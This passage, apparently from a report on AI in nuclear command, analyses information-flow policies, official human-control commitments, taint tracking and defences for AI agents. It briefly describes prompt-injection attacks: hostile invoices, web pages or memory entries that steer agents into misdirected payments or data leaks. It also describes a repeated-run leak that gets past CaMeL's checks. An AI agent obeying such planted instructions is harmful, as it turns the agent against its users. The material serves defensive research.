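3. The light source flashes the packets down the fibre. The detector at the far end has nothing to flash back with.
4. The receiving server checks the packets, rebuilds the file and delivers it. If too many packets are missing, it cannot ask for them again, so the sender often transmits everything more than once.

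The receiving network therefore cannot interfere with the sending network through this link. This holds even if an attacker controls the software on both sides, because the receiving side has no light source. The same restriction prevents the sender from learning whether the file arrived, which is a drawback for a warning message.

A diode gives no protection in the direction that it allows, so its effect depends on which way it points. If it points from the sensor network to the AI's network, the AI can read the sensor data but cannot alter the original feed. That would preserve the direct feed that exposed the false alarm of June 1980. If it points from the AI's network into the operations room, it keeps the room's secrets from the AI and stops the AI from adapting its messages to the officer's replies. But it does not protect integrity, because the AI can still send the room anything.

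In November 2026, Pravda.Ru described a proposed safeguard under which intelligence data would reach command centres only through data diodes with mandatory human operators. Its article opens with a South China Morning Post report on talks between China, Russia and the United States, but it does not attribute the diode proposal to that newspaper or to any government. Two other accounts of the same report, Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA* and RBC-Ukraine's *Україну відсунуть на другий план?*, describe the negotiations without mentioning diodes, so the negotiators probably never discussed them. The proposed diodes would point into the command centre, so protection against bad information would depend entirely on the human operators.

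### How a person reconnects the machines

Suppose the watch officer has two computers on his desk. One shows the AI's assessment, and the other sends the call that convenes a conference. No cable or radio link joins them, they draw power from different supplies, and an inspector has confirmed that neither can affect the other. The officer reads *high* on the first computer and types *convene* on the second.

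The inspector was right about the two computers, which pass the deletion test. The test removes only the AI's commands, so the officer's *convene* stays in the history, and the second computer behaves the same with or without the AI's message.

The result changes if the officer counts as part of the system. His commands then depend on what he has read, so they are no longer fixed inputs. Changing the AI's message changes the probability that the second computer sends a call, so the combined system violates noninterference. An officer who always typed whatever the AI recommended would carry its recommendations to the second computer as reliably as a cable.

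Both results are correct answers to different questions. Proofs about kernels and diodes treat the user as a source of commands and leave out the reasons for those commands. This is reasonable for a proof about a computer, but it becomes misleading if a government cites the isolation of its launch systems as evidence that AI cannot affect a launch.

### Noninterference with a named intermediary

Here the officer's influence is intended. The state wants the AI to affect him and wants him to affect the order, and it wants to exclude only a direct effect of the AI on the order. Write A for the AI, H for the human and D for the machine that sends the order, and let an arrow mean "may affect". The policy is

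A → H, H → D, but not A → D.

Ordinary noninterference cannot express a policy that lets A affect D only through H. A definition that compares only A with D would forbid A from affecting D even through H. The policy is called intransitive because A may affect H and H may affect D, but A may not affect D directly. Thomas Haigh and William Young defined a suitable condition in *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT* (1987), as part of their work on a secure computer for the US military. Rushby adopted their definition in 1992 but argued that their method of proving it was wrong, and he supplied another.

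Their idea was to delete fewer commands. For this policy, let keep(w) be the history w without any command from the AI that comes after the human's last command. Intransitive noninterference requires that

out(w, D) = out(keep(w), D), for every history w.

An AI message may affect the order machine only if the human has acted since the message arrived. The table applies this rule to four short histories.

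| History | What remains | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI sends *high* | Nothing | The order machine must show no effect |
| AI sends *high*; officer types *convene* | Both commands | The rating may affect the order machine |
| Officer types *convene*; AI sends *high* | *Convene* | The late rating must have no effect |
| AI sends *high*; officer types *acknowledge* | Both commands | The rating may affect the order machine |

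Rushby's method of proof changes one of the three unwinding conditions. The new condition applies only to pairs of states that look alike both to D and to whoever gives the command, and it requires the same command to lead from them to states that still look alike to D. The officer's command may therefore carry to the order machine any difference he could see. Murray and colleagues proved a variant of intransitive noninterference for seL4, so proving a policy of this kind is feasible for real software.

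### Van der Meyden's criticism

In the last row of the table, the officer typed *acknowledge*, and the rule then allows the AI's whole message to affect the order machine, even though the officer may not have opened it. Ron van der Meyden argued in *What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?* (2007) that Haigh and Young's definition permits flows that the policy was meant to prevent.

His main example involves two sources and two intermediaries. In a nuclear version, one AI reports to an intelligence analyst and another reports to the watch officer, and both people can write to a conference display. Each AI sends a message, and then the analyst and the officer each press a key. Because both people acted after both messages, the older definition deletes nothing, so it allows the display to reveal which AI sent its message first. Neither the analyst nor the officer could have known the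 order, since each sees only one of the AIs, so the information reached the display without passing through anyone entitled to send it.

Van der Meyden's remedy tracks what each participant could have learned. A person's action may pass on only information that the policy had allowed to reach that person by then. The order of the two messages had reached neither the analyst nor the officer, so the display must not reveal it. He also proved that Rushby's unwinding conditions match this stricter definition exactly, so earlier proofs that used those conditions already satisfy it.

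Another of van der Meyden's definitions rules out forwarding an unread message, because it allows participants to pass on only what they have observed. An officer who forwards a computer file could break this rule, because the file may contain data that never appeared on his screen. An officer who reads the assessment and retypes its conclusion on a separate machine would satisfy it, though this takes longer. This definition is the most suitable for an arrangement that depends on a human intermediary, since the others would let him pass on material he has never seen.

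### What "a human in the loop" guarantees

Officials often promise to keep a human in the loop. This usually means that the machine advises, the human gives the orders, and the machine cannot give orders itself. In the terms used here, that closely fits the policy A → H and H → D, but not A → D. This comparison is an inference, since neither officials nor the computer scientists describe it this way.

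The policy rules out software that launches weapons automatically when a threat score passes some threshold. An attacker who takes over the AI cannot send an order and has to persuade a person to do it, which takes longer and may fail. Engineers can also build and check the part of the policy that applies to machines.

Intransitive noninterference does not limit how much the AI influences the person. Two officers with the same pair of computers might use the AI's rating differently. The first convenes a conference whenever the rating is high and never otherwise. The second compares the rating with the satellite and radar data and telephones a colleague before he decides. Both arrangements satisfy intransitive noninterference, even under the strictest of van der Meyden's definitions, and the same proof covers both. The definition restricts how the order machine responds to the officer's commands,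 but not how those commands depend on what he has read.

It also does not ensure that the advice is good. War on the Rocks (2026) refers to a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during the American operation against Iran. The brief account gives no details of who handled the report. If people read it and passed it on in the normal way, the false information would have followed the permitted route throughout.

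"Human control" can reasonably mean that the person on the route between the machines understands the situation and exercises judgment. A government that means this has to specify it separately, because the machines can meet the flow policy whether or not anyone exercises judgment. The summary of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements to turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards.

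Governments have seldom specified the human decision-maker's role. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) compared the nuclear postures of China, India and the United States and found little official clarity, so it had to use technical, media and industry reports to work out where the three states might be applying "meaningful control", "human judgement" and "human control".

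### Official commitments as flow policies

AI could affect a nuclear strike at three stages: when people inform the decision, when someone makes it, and when forces carry it out. The official commitments differ mainly in which stages they cover. None of them is worded in terms of information flow, so what follows is an interpretation.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the widest promise. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, which Shanahan quotes, they committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the route from A to H. On a strict reading, a person would have to control each critical step by which an assessment reaches the President, so an AI summary could not go to him unchecked. On a looser reading, people would only have to take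 part somewhere in preparing the briefing. On either reading, the AI may still affect what the President hears. The paper does not mention AI, and the word "critical" leaves each government to decide which actions the promise covers.

Shanahan notes that this wording appeared in the original draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI, but that the published version does not refer to nuclear weapons. Similar wording later appeared in the "Blueprint for Action" that officials adopted at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. According to Fortune (2024), the Blueprint is not legally binding, China did not sign it, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

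In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House wording, quoted in Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). The agreement covers the decision itself but does not explicitly cover the information that leads to it. Both governments could say they had kept it even if an AI had chosen every report and drafted every option that a President saw, as long as the President then picked one of the options.

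The US Congress concentrated on the last stage. In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025 (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), it declared that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It named three: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The second is an integrity rule in the technical sense, since it protects a trusted message from forgery or alteration. All three apply after or alongside the President's decision. Earlier in the section, Congress describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks, so it welcomes AI at the stage where it could influence him. The section is a statement of policy and sets no penalty or test.

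The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 in December 2025. Pravda.Ru summarises it as a call for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems and a ban on AI starting a strike on its own. If "command systems" includes early warning, the resolution is broader than the Biden-Xi statement. According to Pravda.Ru, no nuclear-armed state backed it, and those states said its vague language could restrict military development. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

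| Commitment | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | Human control of "critical" actions | Implied | Human control of "critical" actions |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| Section 1638, US law | Not covered; AI welcome in early warning | Assumes that the President decides | Positive human actions; valid messages |
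| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Covered only if warning counts as "command" | AI may not start a strike on its own | Human control |

All four rule out, or nearly rule out, a launch by AI alone. None limits how much advice may influence the decision-maker, and only the 2022 wording clearly applies to advice.

### The talks of November 2026

Trump and Xi returned to the subject when they met in September 2026. The Chinese account affirmed that AI must remain under human control, and the American account announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. War on the Rocks points out that these arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them.

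Two months later the South China Morning Post reported that China, the United States and Russia were discussing a joint pledge ahead of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Diário de Notícias, the proposals included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and a joint statement against nuclear war. Russia was more cautious than China about formal limits and had not publicly endorsed the understanding between Beijing and Washington. RBC-Ukraine reported that one of the Morning Post's sources thought the AI pledge relatively easy because it required no radical change of policy. That is plausible, since the pledge would forbid a direct route from AI to launch, which no state is known to have built, and would still let AI advise the people who decide. The pledge might still be worth having, because it would make a direct route harder to build later.

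The three presidents met on 19 November, but their declaration left out the AI pledge and did not mention AI or human control. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, judged that the declaration offered general principles without specific measures.

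Trump and Xi reached an understanding of their own, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave no agreed text, so his words may not reflect what the presidents settled. Taken literally, they are weaker than the policy of a human in the loop, which requires all of the AI's influence on the order to pass through a person. Bessent's version requires only that a person be involved in the launch, so an AI could send the targets directly to the weapons while an officer approved the time of the attack.

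## Taint tracking and why everything ends up marked as untrusted

Proofs about machines cover an AI's assessment up to the officer's screen, but not the reports, briefings and decisions that people base on it. Taint tracking comes closest to covering those too. It marks data from an untrusted source, along with everything computed from that data. If the mark survived every step, a commander could at least see which of his papers depended on an AI. Programmers have long used taint tracking to stop text typed by strangers from running as commands on a company's database.

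### Following the mark through a program

A source is a place where untrusted data enters a program. A sink is an operation that should act only on trusted data. Propagation rules carry the untrusted mark from source to sink. The program below reads a sensor report and an AI rating, then decides whether to convene a conference.

```
1  s = read_sensors()
2  a = read_ai_rating()
3  note = "AI rating: " + a
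4  alarm = "no"
5  if s == "launch":  alarm = "yes"
6  if a == "high":    alarm = "yes"
7  save(note)
8  summon(alarm)
```

The sensors are trusted and the AI is not, so line 2 is the source. Line 8 is the sink: it convenes a conference if it receives "yes", and it accepts only trusted values. Line 7 writes to a log that accepts anything. On a night with quiet sensors and a high rating, the tracker works as follows:

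1. After lines 1 and 2, *s* is trusted and *a* is untrusted.
2. Line 3 joins the programmer's own words to the rating, so *note* becomes untrusted. This is an explicit flow, because the program copies the untrusted data itself.
3. Line 4 sets *alarm* to "no". The programmer wrote that word, so *alarm* is trusted.
4. Line 5 does nothing, because the sensors are quiet.
5. Line 6 changes *alarm* to "yes" because the rating is high.
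6. Line 7 saves the untrusted note, which the log allows.
7. Line 8 should convene a conference only if *alarm* is trusted.

A tracker that followed only copied data would leave *alarm* trusted after line 6, since the programmer wrote the word "yes" too. The AI would then have convened the conference through an implicit flow. To catch this, the tracker keeps one more label, the program-counter label, written pc. It records whether untrusted data helped to determine which line the program is now running. When the program enters a branch with an untrusted condition, pc becomes untrusted until the branch ends. Each assignment x = e then follows the rule

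L(x) = L(e) ⊔ pc.

On line 6 the word "yes" is trusted but pc is untrusted, so *alarm* becomes untrusted and the tracker blocks the call on line 8.

### What each kind of mistake costs

A tracker can still miss a flow, because it only sees the lines that run. This program contains the same sink:

```
alarm = "yes"
calm = true
if a == "high":  calm = false
if calm:         alarm = "no"
summon(alarm)
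```

If the rating is high, *calm* becomes false and untrusted. The next branch therefore doesn't run, and *alarm* keeps its original value, "yes", and its trusted label. If the rating is low, the first branch doesn't run, so *calm* stays true and trusted. The second branch then sets *alarm* to "no" under a trusted condition. Either way, the sink accepts the value of *alarm*, which always matches the AI's rating. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) traces the example to J. S. Fenton in the 1970s. It reports the same gap in CaMeL, a recent security system for AI agents, which raised a variable's label only on the branch that the program took.

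This is under-marking, and it creates false confidence. The sink accepts the AI's choice as trusted, and anyone who later inspects the labels will conclude that the AI played no part.

A tracker can close the gap by examining both branches in advance and marking every variable that either could change, but it then marks too many. In the first program, line 6 could always change *alarm*, so *alarm* is now untrusted every night. The tracker therefore blocks every call to convene a conference, even when the trusted sensors report a launch and the AI's rating is low. This could mean that nobody responds to a real attack.

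The programmer can avoid this by having the program convene the conference when the sensors report a launch, before it reads the rating. The rating then has to reach the decision by another route, most obviously a screen that an officer reads.

### An exercise on the live displays

On 9 November 1979, untrusted data reached trusted displays without any mark. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation appeared on the live warning display at its headquarters and on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that nobody could explain why the test software got into the live display, correcting newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

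Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo, which the White House aide Odom forwarded with his own note in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that the staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Other equipment revealed the error, because NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way while working radars detected none and working satellites showed no launches. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within a minute, and the threat assessment conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD's assessment, possibly because it counts from a different moment. Ten fighters still took off because of the alarm, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President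 aboard.

With a visible mark, the officers would have known at once what they had to work out by comparing displays. But taint tracking protects only the parts of a system that do the tracking. Since NORAD never established how the simulation got into the live system, nobody knows whether a mark would have stayed attached to it. A stricter rule that hid all unmarked data would have prevented this alarm, but it could also have hidden a real attack if a fault had removed the mark from genuine sensor data.

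NORAD chose separation instead. It began warning everyone concerned before connecting the test computer to the main system, and then moved testing to a separate site that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

*NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) describes two smaller incidents that show how marks fail. On 5 March 1980, a radar computer processing simulated targets classified one of them as real. Propagation failed here, because the data was known to be simulated when it entered but the computer did not preserve that information. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. This time propagation worked, but the data was mislabeled from the start. The second mistake caused no alarm because NORAD had told all users about the test 72 hours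 earlier, turned on test indicator lights, and opened a voice line between them. These precautions also served as labels, and because they were outside the data system, the wrong switch setting could not remove them.

The repairs after the false alarm of June 1980 also included a label for test messages. NORAD used these messages to check the lines to the other command posts, and they had the same format as a real warning. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD gave them a separate format with no field for missiles, so a corrupted test message would look like a broken line check.

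### The low-water mark

Taint tracking marks data, whereas Biba's gentler integrity rule, the low-water-mark rule, marks the reader. When a subject *s* reads an object *o*, its label changes to

L(s) ⊔ L(o),

and everything it writes from then on is at least that restrictive. (Biba pictured trust as height, so his reader sinks, whereas in the lattice used here the same change is a step up.) Reading trusted material afterwards does not undo the change.

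This is often workable for a program, because the user starts a fresh copy for each task, and a copy that has read something untrusted ends when its task is done. But a staff officer has to remain the same subject all day. The schedule below is invented.

| Time | What the officer reads | His label afterwards | What he then writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Radar log | Trusted | Shift report: trusted |
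| 08:00 | Maintenance record for a ground station | Trusted | Equipment status: trusted |
| 09:30 | Intelligence digest with one paragraph drafted by an AI | Untrusted | Comments on the digest: untrusted |
| 11:00 | Satellite status report | Untrusted | Summary of that report: untrusted |
| 14:00 | His own shift report from 07:00 | Untrusted | Corrected copy: untrusted |
| 17:00 | Nothing new | Untrusted | Handover note for the night shift: untrusted |

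The AI wrote one paragraph of one document, and by evening four of the officer's six papers are marked untrusted because of it. The 11:00 summary might contain only facts from a trusted report, but the rule marks it anyway because nobody can check whether the digest affected which facts he chose. The labels depend heavily on the order in which he reads. If he had read the digest last, everything except his comments and the handover note would have stayed trusted. The night officer reads the handover note first, so she is marked untrusted before she opens anything else.

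This is label creep, and it can happen quickly. If 5% of the documents in a headquarters contain something from an AI, and an officer reads 30 randomly chosen documents a day, the probability that he is still trusted at the end of the first day is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. After ten working days it is about one in five million. If five such officers had all read different documents, a briefing assembled from their papers on the first evening would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being trusted. In practice, officers read many of the same documents, which slows the spread, but they also speed it up by reading one another's papers.

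Once nearly every paper is marked "untrusted", a commander learns very little from the label. It appears both on an assessment that an AI wrote entirely and on an equipment report whose author glanced at an AI-drafted paragraph last week. He could ignore the label or refuse almost everything he is given to read.

### Models that mix their inputs

Language models create the same difficulty for engineers. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to read email or make payments. Its main weakness is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or message and the model obeys it. The model processes its user's request and the hostile text together as one stream of words. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), separating the influence of different sources inside a model remains an unsolved research problem. A cautious tracker must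 therefore treat everything a model writes as dependent on everything it has read, which amounts to applying the low-water-mark rule to a conversation.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's trust label can only fall as the agent reads, so label creep occurs there too. The paper proves that once the label has fallen too far for some action, no further reading can make that action permissible again. Somebody has to grant an exception or transform the data, or the agent has to do the risky reading somewhere that does not affect its main conversation.

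Most recent designs try to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted material and returns values to that program, but it cannot use tools. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the first model writes the steps (find the invoice, extract the amount and account, make the payment) without seeing the invoice, so hostile text in the invoice cannot add a step. That text can still supply a false account number, so CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before each tool call.

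FIDES, by Manuel Costa and colleagues (2025), lets its planning model choose one step at a time. The planner's label combines the labels of everything it has read, and FIDES checks this label before every action. To prevent label creep, FIDES can store an untrusted result in a hidden variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the contents. The contents are still marked untrusted, but they don't affect the planner's label.

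Both designs have to deal with memory. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves the details of a hostile invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, when the user mentions "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The SPA system stores each result with its label and shows the planner only a description of what is stored. The planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs and cannot revise it. SPA also carries labels through every step that uses the data, so a summary of an untrusted invoice is also untrusted, however much the wording has changed. A headquarters that labelled its papers would need the same rule for AI summaries, because otherwise a paragraph would lose its label as soon as someone rewrote it.

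### A guarantee for a model nobody can inspect

CaMeL was published without a proof that its tracking is complete, and the proof for FIDES covers only one kind of agent. Garby and colleagues set out to prove noninterference for a whole programming language, LLMbda, which can be used to write many kinds of agents. Every value in LLMbda has a label, as does the conversation with the model, and the model's reply takes the conversation's label. The command *fork* makes a temporary copy of the conversation, uses it for a task and then discards it, while *clear* empties the conversation.

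Their theorem is a version of the probabilistic condition that the watch officer failed to meet, but it does not cover runs that never finish. A computer has checked the proof, which applies even to agents that write new code and run it.

The proof assumes only that the model returns a random reply with probabilities set by the conversation. If two runs reach the same trusted conversation, the reply has the same probabilities in both, however the model works internally. Untrusted text can therefore change only replies that are already labelled untrusted. A program can still relabel an untrusted value as trusted, but only with an explicit *endorse* command, which a reviewer can find.

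The exception for runs that never finish becomes serious when runs can be repeated. Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL's tracking ran inside an ordinary loop that tried again whenever a security check blocked an attempt. Whether a check blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so an attacker who could trigger enough attempts could learn the whole secret one bit at a time. LLMbda's theorem also allows a one-bit leak of this kind per run, so anyone who uses it has to limit or track the repetitions.

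FIDES has a different weak point. Garby and colleagues note that it has an option, which was off in FIDES's own evaluation, to let very small values such as a yes or no pass a check on the grounds that they can have only limited influence. In the watch-officer example, the AI's rating has only two possible values, yet it raised the probability of a needless conference from 1% to 20%. The option may still be reasonable for many office tasks.

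### What the protection costs

Researchers have tested several of these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks with tools such as email and banking, and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. The table gives the main results.

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent written in LLMbda (Garby and colleagues) | AgentDojo's banking tasks, 1,296 runs under attack | 2 runs | About the same as CaMeL with its policy checks off; turning them on halved CaMeL's figure |
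| SPA (Girrens and Wang) | AgentDojo, one request at a time | 0.0% | 29.0%, against 53.0% without flow control |
| SPA (Girrens and Wang) | Their own version of AgentDojo, with several linked requests | 0.2% | 35.3%, against 62.5% without flow control |
| APPA (Kravchenko and colleagues) | A public security benchmark and a set of business tasks, 1,320 runs with APPA's protection | None seen | 64.2% to 91% |

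The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the tasks, attacks and policies differ. The two rows for SPA are the most informative, since each compares the same system with and without flow control. With flow control, SPA failed almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Girrens and Wang found that the main cause was the integrity check, which rejected plans in which an untrusted result determined a sensitive action. Many legitimate tasks require such plans. Paying an invoice, for example, requires using the amount written on it. This supports the argument that useful advice must interfere, but the evidence comes from office work, not nuclear decisions.

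APPA did better partly because a blocked agent still has ways to proceed. It can open a disposable branch, read the untrusted material there, and bring back only an answer in a fixed form, such as one item from a short list. The branch's label falls, but the main conversation's label doesn't change. An authority (a person or a program) can also approve a single action without changing any label. Both options keep the agent useful, but they are exceptions to noninterference, which Kravchenko and colleagues do not claim for agents in general.

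No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, but the true success rate could still be about one in 440, even if future attacks resemble the ones tested. Someone who wanted to affect a nuclear warning would presumably prepare new ones. A proof doesn't depend on guessing the attacks, but it only shows that the program enforces its policy, and the policy may permit something harmful.

### Looking for influence afterwards

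All these systems assume the worst about a model that has read untrusted text. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try instead to find out which sources actually affected an action. Their tool, NeuroTaint, examines the log of an agent's work after the event and looks for three kinds of flow:

- **Rewritten content.** A hostile web page tells the agent to include a patient's confidential details in a memo, but in polished language. No sentence in the memo matches the original note, so NeuroTaint compares meaning as well as wording.
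- **Influence on a choice.** A false search result tells the agent to send its findings to an outside website, and the agent picks a different tool from the one it would normally use. NeuroTaint replaces the search result with neutral text and assesses whether the agent would still have taken the action.
- **Delayed use.** The agent stores a document in one session and draws on it days later. NeuroTaint keeps a record of the document's origin between sessions.

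The second method is the most relevant to advice, because advice often changes a decision without any of its wording appearing in that decision. It is also meant to supply the second run that a noninterference test requires.

In 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. However, Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the three kinds of flow that their tool looks for, and FIDES was built to block dangerous actions rather than explain them afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such tools, classes the papers on both systems as preprints that have not passed peer review, and advises more caution about findings in this area. Even if these figures are accurate, NeuroTaint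 misses about one real flow in fifteen, so it can help an investigator but cannot support a guarantee.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. Even perfect taint tracking would show only that an AI's assessment had affected a decision. The commander would still need to know whether the assessment was a good reason for the decision.

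### From a model's context to a person's memory

None of these systems was designed for human readers, so what follows is an inference. The parts that work on documents carry over fairly well. A headquarters can mark AI-drafted text where it enters, keep the mark on every summary and translation, and store it with the file so that it persists. It can also require an explicit, recorded step before anyone treats the text as trusted. The marks would track where the text came from rather than what its readers were thinking, so they would miss implicit flows through people. They would also spread much more slowly than under the low-water-mark rule.

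Separating roles partly carries over to people. One officer could read the AI's assessment and answer a fixed question about it, while the officer who decides sees only the answer. The first officer would fill the role of CaMeL's second model or APPA's disposable branch. This would shield the deciding officer from persuasive wording and irrelevant details, but it would not make the answer trustworthy. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a compromised branch can still return a false answer in the permitted form, and an honest officer misled by the AI could do the same. The two officers would also have to avoid discussing the assessment, which is harder to enforce between people in one room than between two programs.

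Deletion does not carry over to human officers. When LLMbda discards a forked conversation, the text is gone, and the model's next reply in the main conversation can depend on it only through a value that the program has kept and labelled. The proof relies on this. An officer who has read an alarming assessment cannot return to his earlier state of mind, even if ordered to disregard it. He also cannot reliably report which of his beliefs came from the assessment, and psychologists have evidence on this point.

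A command can get something like a cleared context by replacing the person. If a watch officer has seen an assessment that turns out to be unreliable, a colleague who has not seen it can take over and judge the sensor data afresh, as long as the handover does not include the assessment. This takes time and a second qualified officer. It is hardly possible for the President, because the decision is his alone and a warning may leave him less than ten minutes.

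## Why influence cannot be traced through a person's judgment

An officer who has read an AI's assessment cannot forget it at will, and he may not know how it affected his decision. People often call this influence untraceable, which can mean that nobody recorded what he read, that he cannot report what influenced him, or that no single item changed his decision. Better record-keeping helps only in the first case.

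### Three meanings of "untraceable"

Some influences leave no record. Suppose an analyst moves a missile report up the morning briefing because of an AI summary he saw on a colleague's screen. No log connects the summary to his decision, so an investigator would not know to ask about it. A headquarters could fix much of this by logging what people open and requiring them to disclose what else they see. An investigator could then find out what the analyst saw, but the records would not show whether it affected him.

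Unreliable self-reports are harder to deal with. A watch officer reads a radar report and an AI assessment, convenes a conference, and says honestly that the radar report convinced him. The log shows that he read both. He may still be wrong about which one convinced him, and he can't check by introspecting again.

In other cases no single item made the difference. Suppose the officer would convene a conference on the strength of either a satellite report or a high rating from the AI, and tonight he has both. He would still have convened it if either had been missing, but not if both had. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Neither item was decisive, so even complete records and perfect self-knowledge would not single one out.

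The rating still had some role, and Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure it in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count the smallest number k of other things that would have to change before the item in question made the difference, and set its degree of responsibility at

1 / (k + 1).

For the officer with two sufficient warnings, the satellite report would have to change before the rating could make a difference, so k is 1 and the rating's responsibility is 1/2. With four sufficient warnings, it would be 1/4. The officer violates noninterference, because the rating alone would have persuaded him on a night when the satellites reported nothing. However, calculating responsibility requires knowing how he would have responded to each combination of warnings, and his own account is a doubtful source for that.

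### What people can say about their own reasons

The best-known evidence against such accounts comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

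Another of their experiments is closer to the case of an officer who reads advice. Students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various products. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such sets, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

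Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by applying common ideas about what causes such choices. Outsiders who heard only a description of an experiment tended to guess the same reasons that the participants gave. If the same is true of a watch officer, he might say "the radar convinced me" whether or not it did, because that is what people would expect to convince a well-trained officer.

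Other psychologists thought this conclusion too sweeping. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report what they are currently attending to much more accurately than why they did something earlier. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), questioned the stocking study. Shoppers who inspected the pairs from left to right, and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse, would tend to choose one on the right. Position would then have affected their choice only by setting the order of inspection, so they could reasonably deny that position was their reason.

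Adam Morris and colleagues found in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes* (2025) that people choosing between options with several features could report fairly accurately how much weight they had given each feature. An officer might therefore be able to say how heavily he weighed the AI's rating against the radar, but he is probably less able to say whether the order of topics in an AI summary affected him. This is an inference from studies of everyday choices, and nobody appears to have tested it on warning officers.

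### Memories without labels

An officer may also forget which of his beliefs came from the AI. A taint tracker stores a source mark with the data, but *Source Monitoring* (1993), by Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay, explains that a memory doesn't usually carry such a label. People work out the source when they remember, using clues such as how vivid the memory is, what details come with it, and where such information would normally come from.

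People can remember information but forget a warning that came with it. In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of names and told them that none were famous. This helped people reject those names in a test immediately afterwards. A day later, they were more likely to call those names famous than nonfamous names they had never seen. The names still felt familiar, but people had forgotten why. An officer could similarly remember a claim about an adversary's submarines and forget that it came from an AI assessment marked "untrusted".

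In *Cryptomnesia* (1989), Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of four take turns naming items in a category, such as sports or musical instruments. They later asked each person to recall their own contributions and add new ones. Depending on the task, about 3% to 9% of the answers repeated what someone else had said. Most answers were correct, so source memory is useful, but a staff that shares hundreds of facts during a shift would probably make some of these mistakes, and nobody would know which facts were affected.

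### Information that someone has withdrawn

If a command tells everyone who read a faulty AI assessment to disregard it, experiments on corrected news reports suggest that some of its effect will remain. For *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire.

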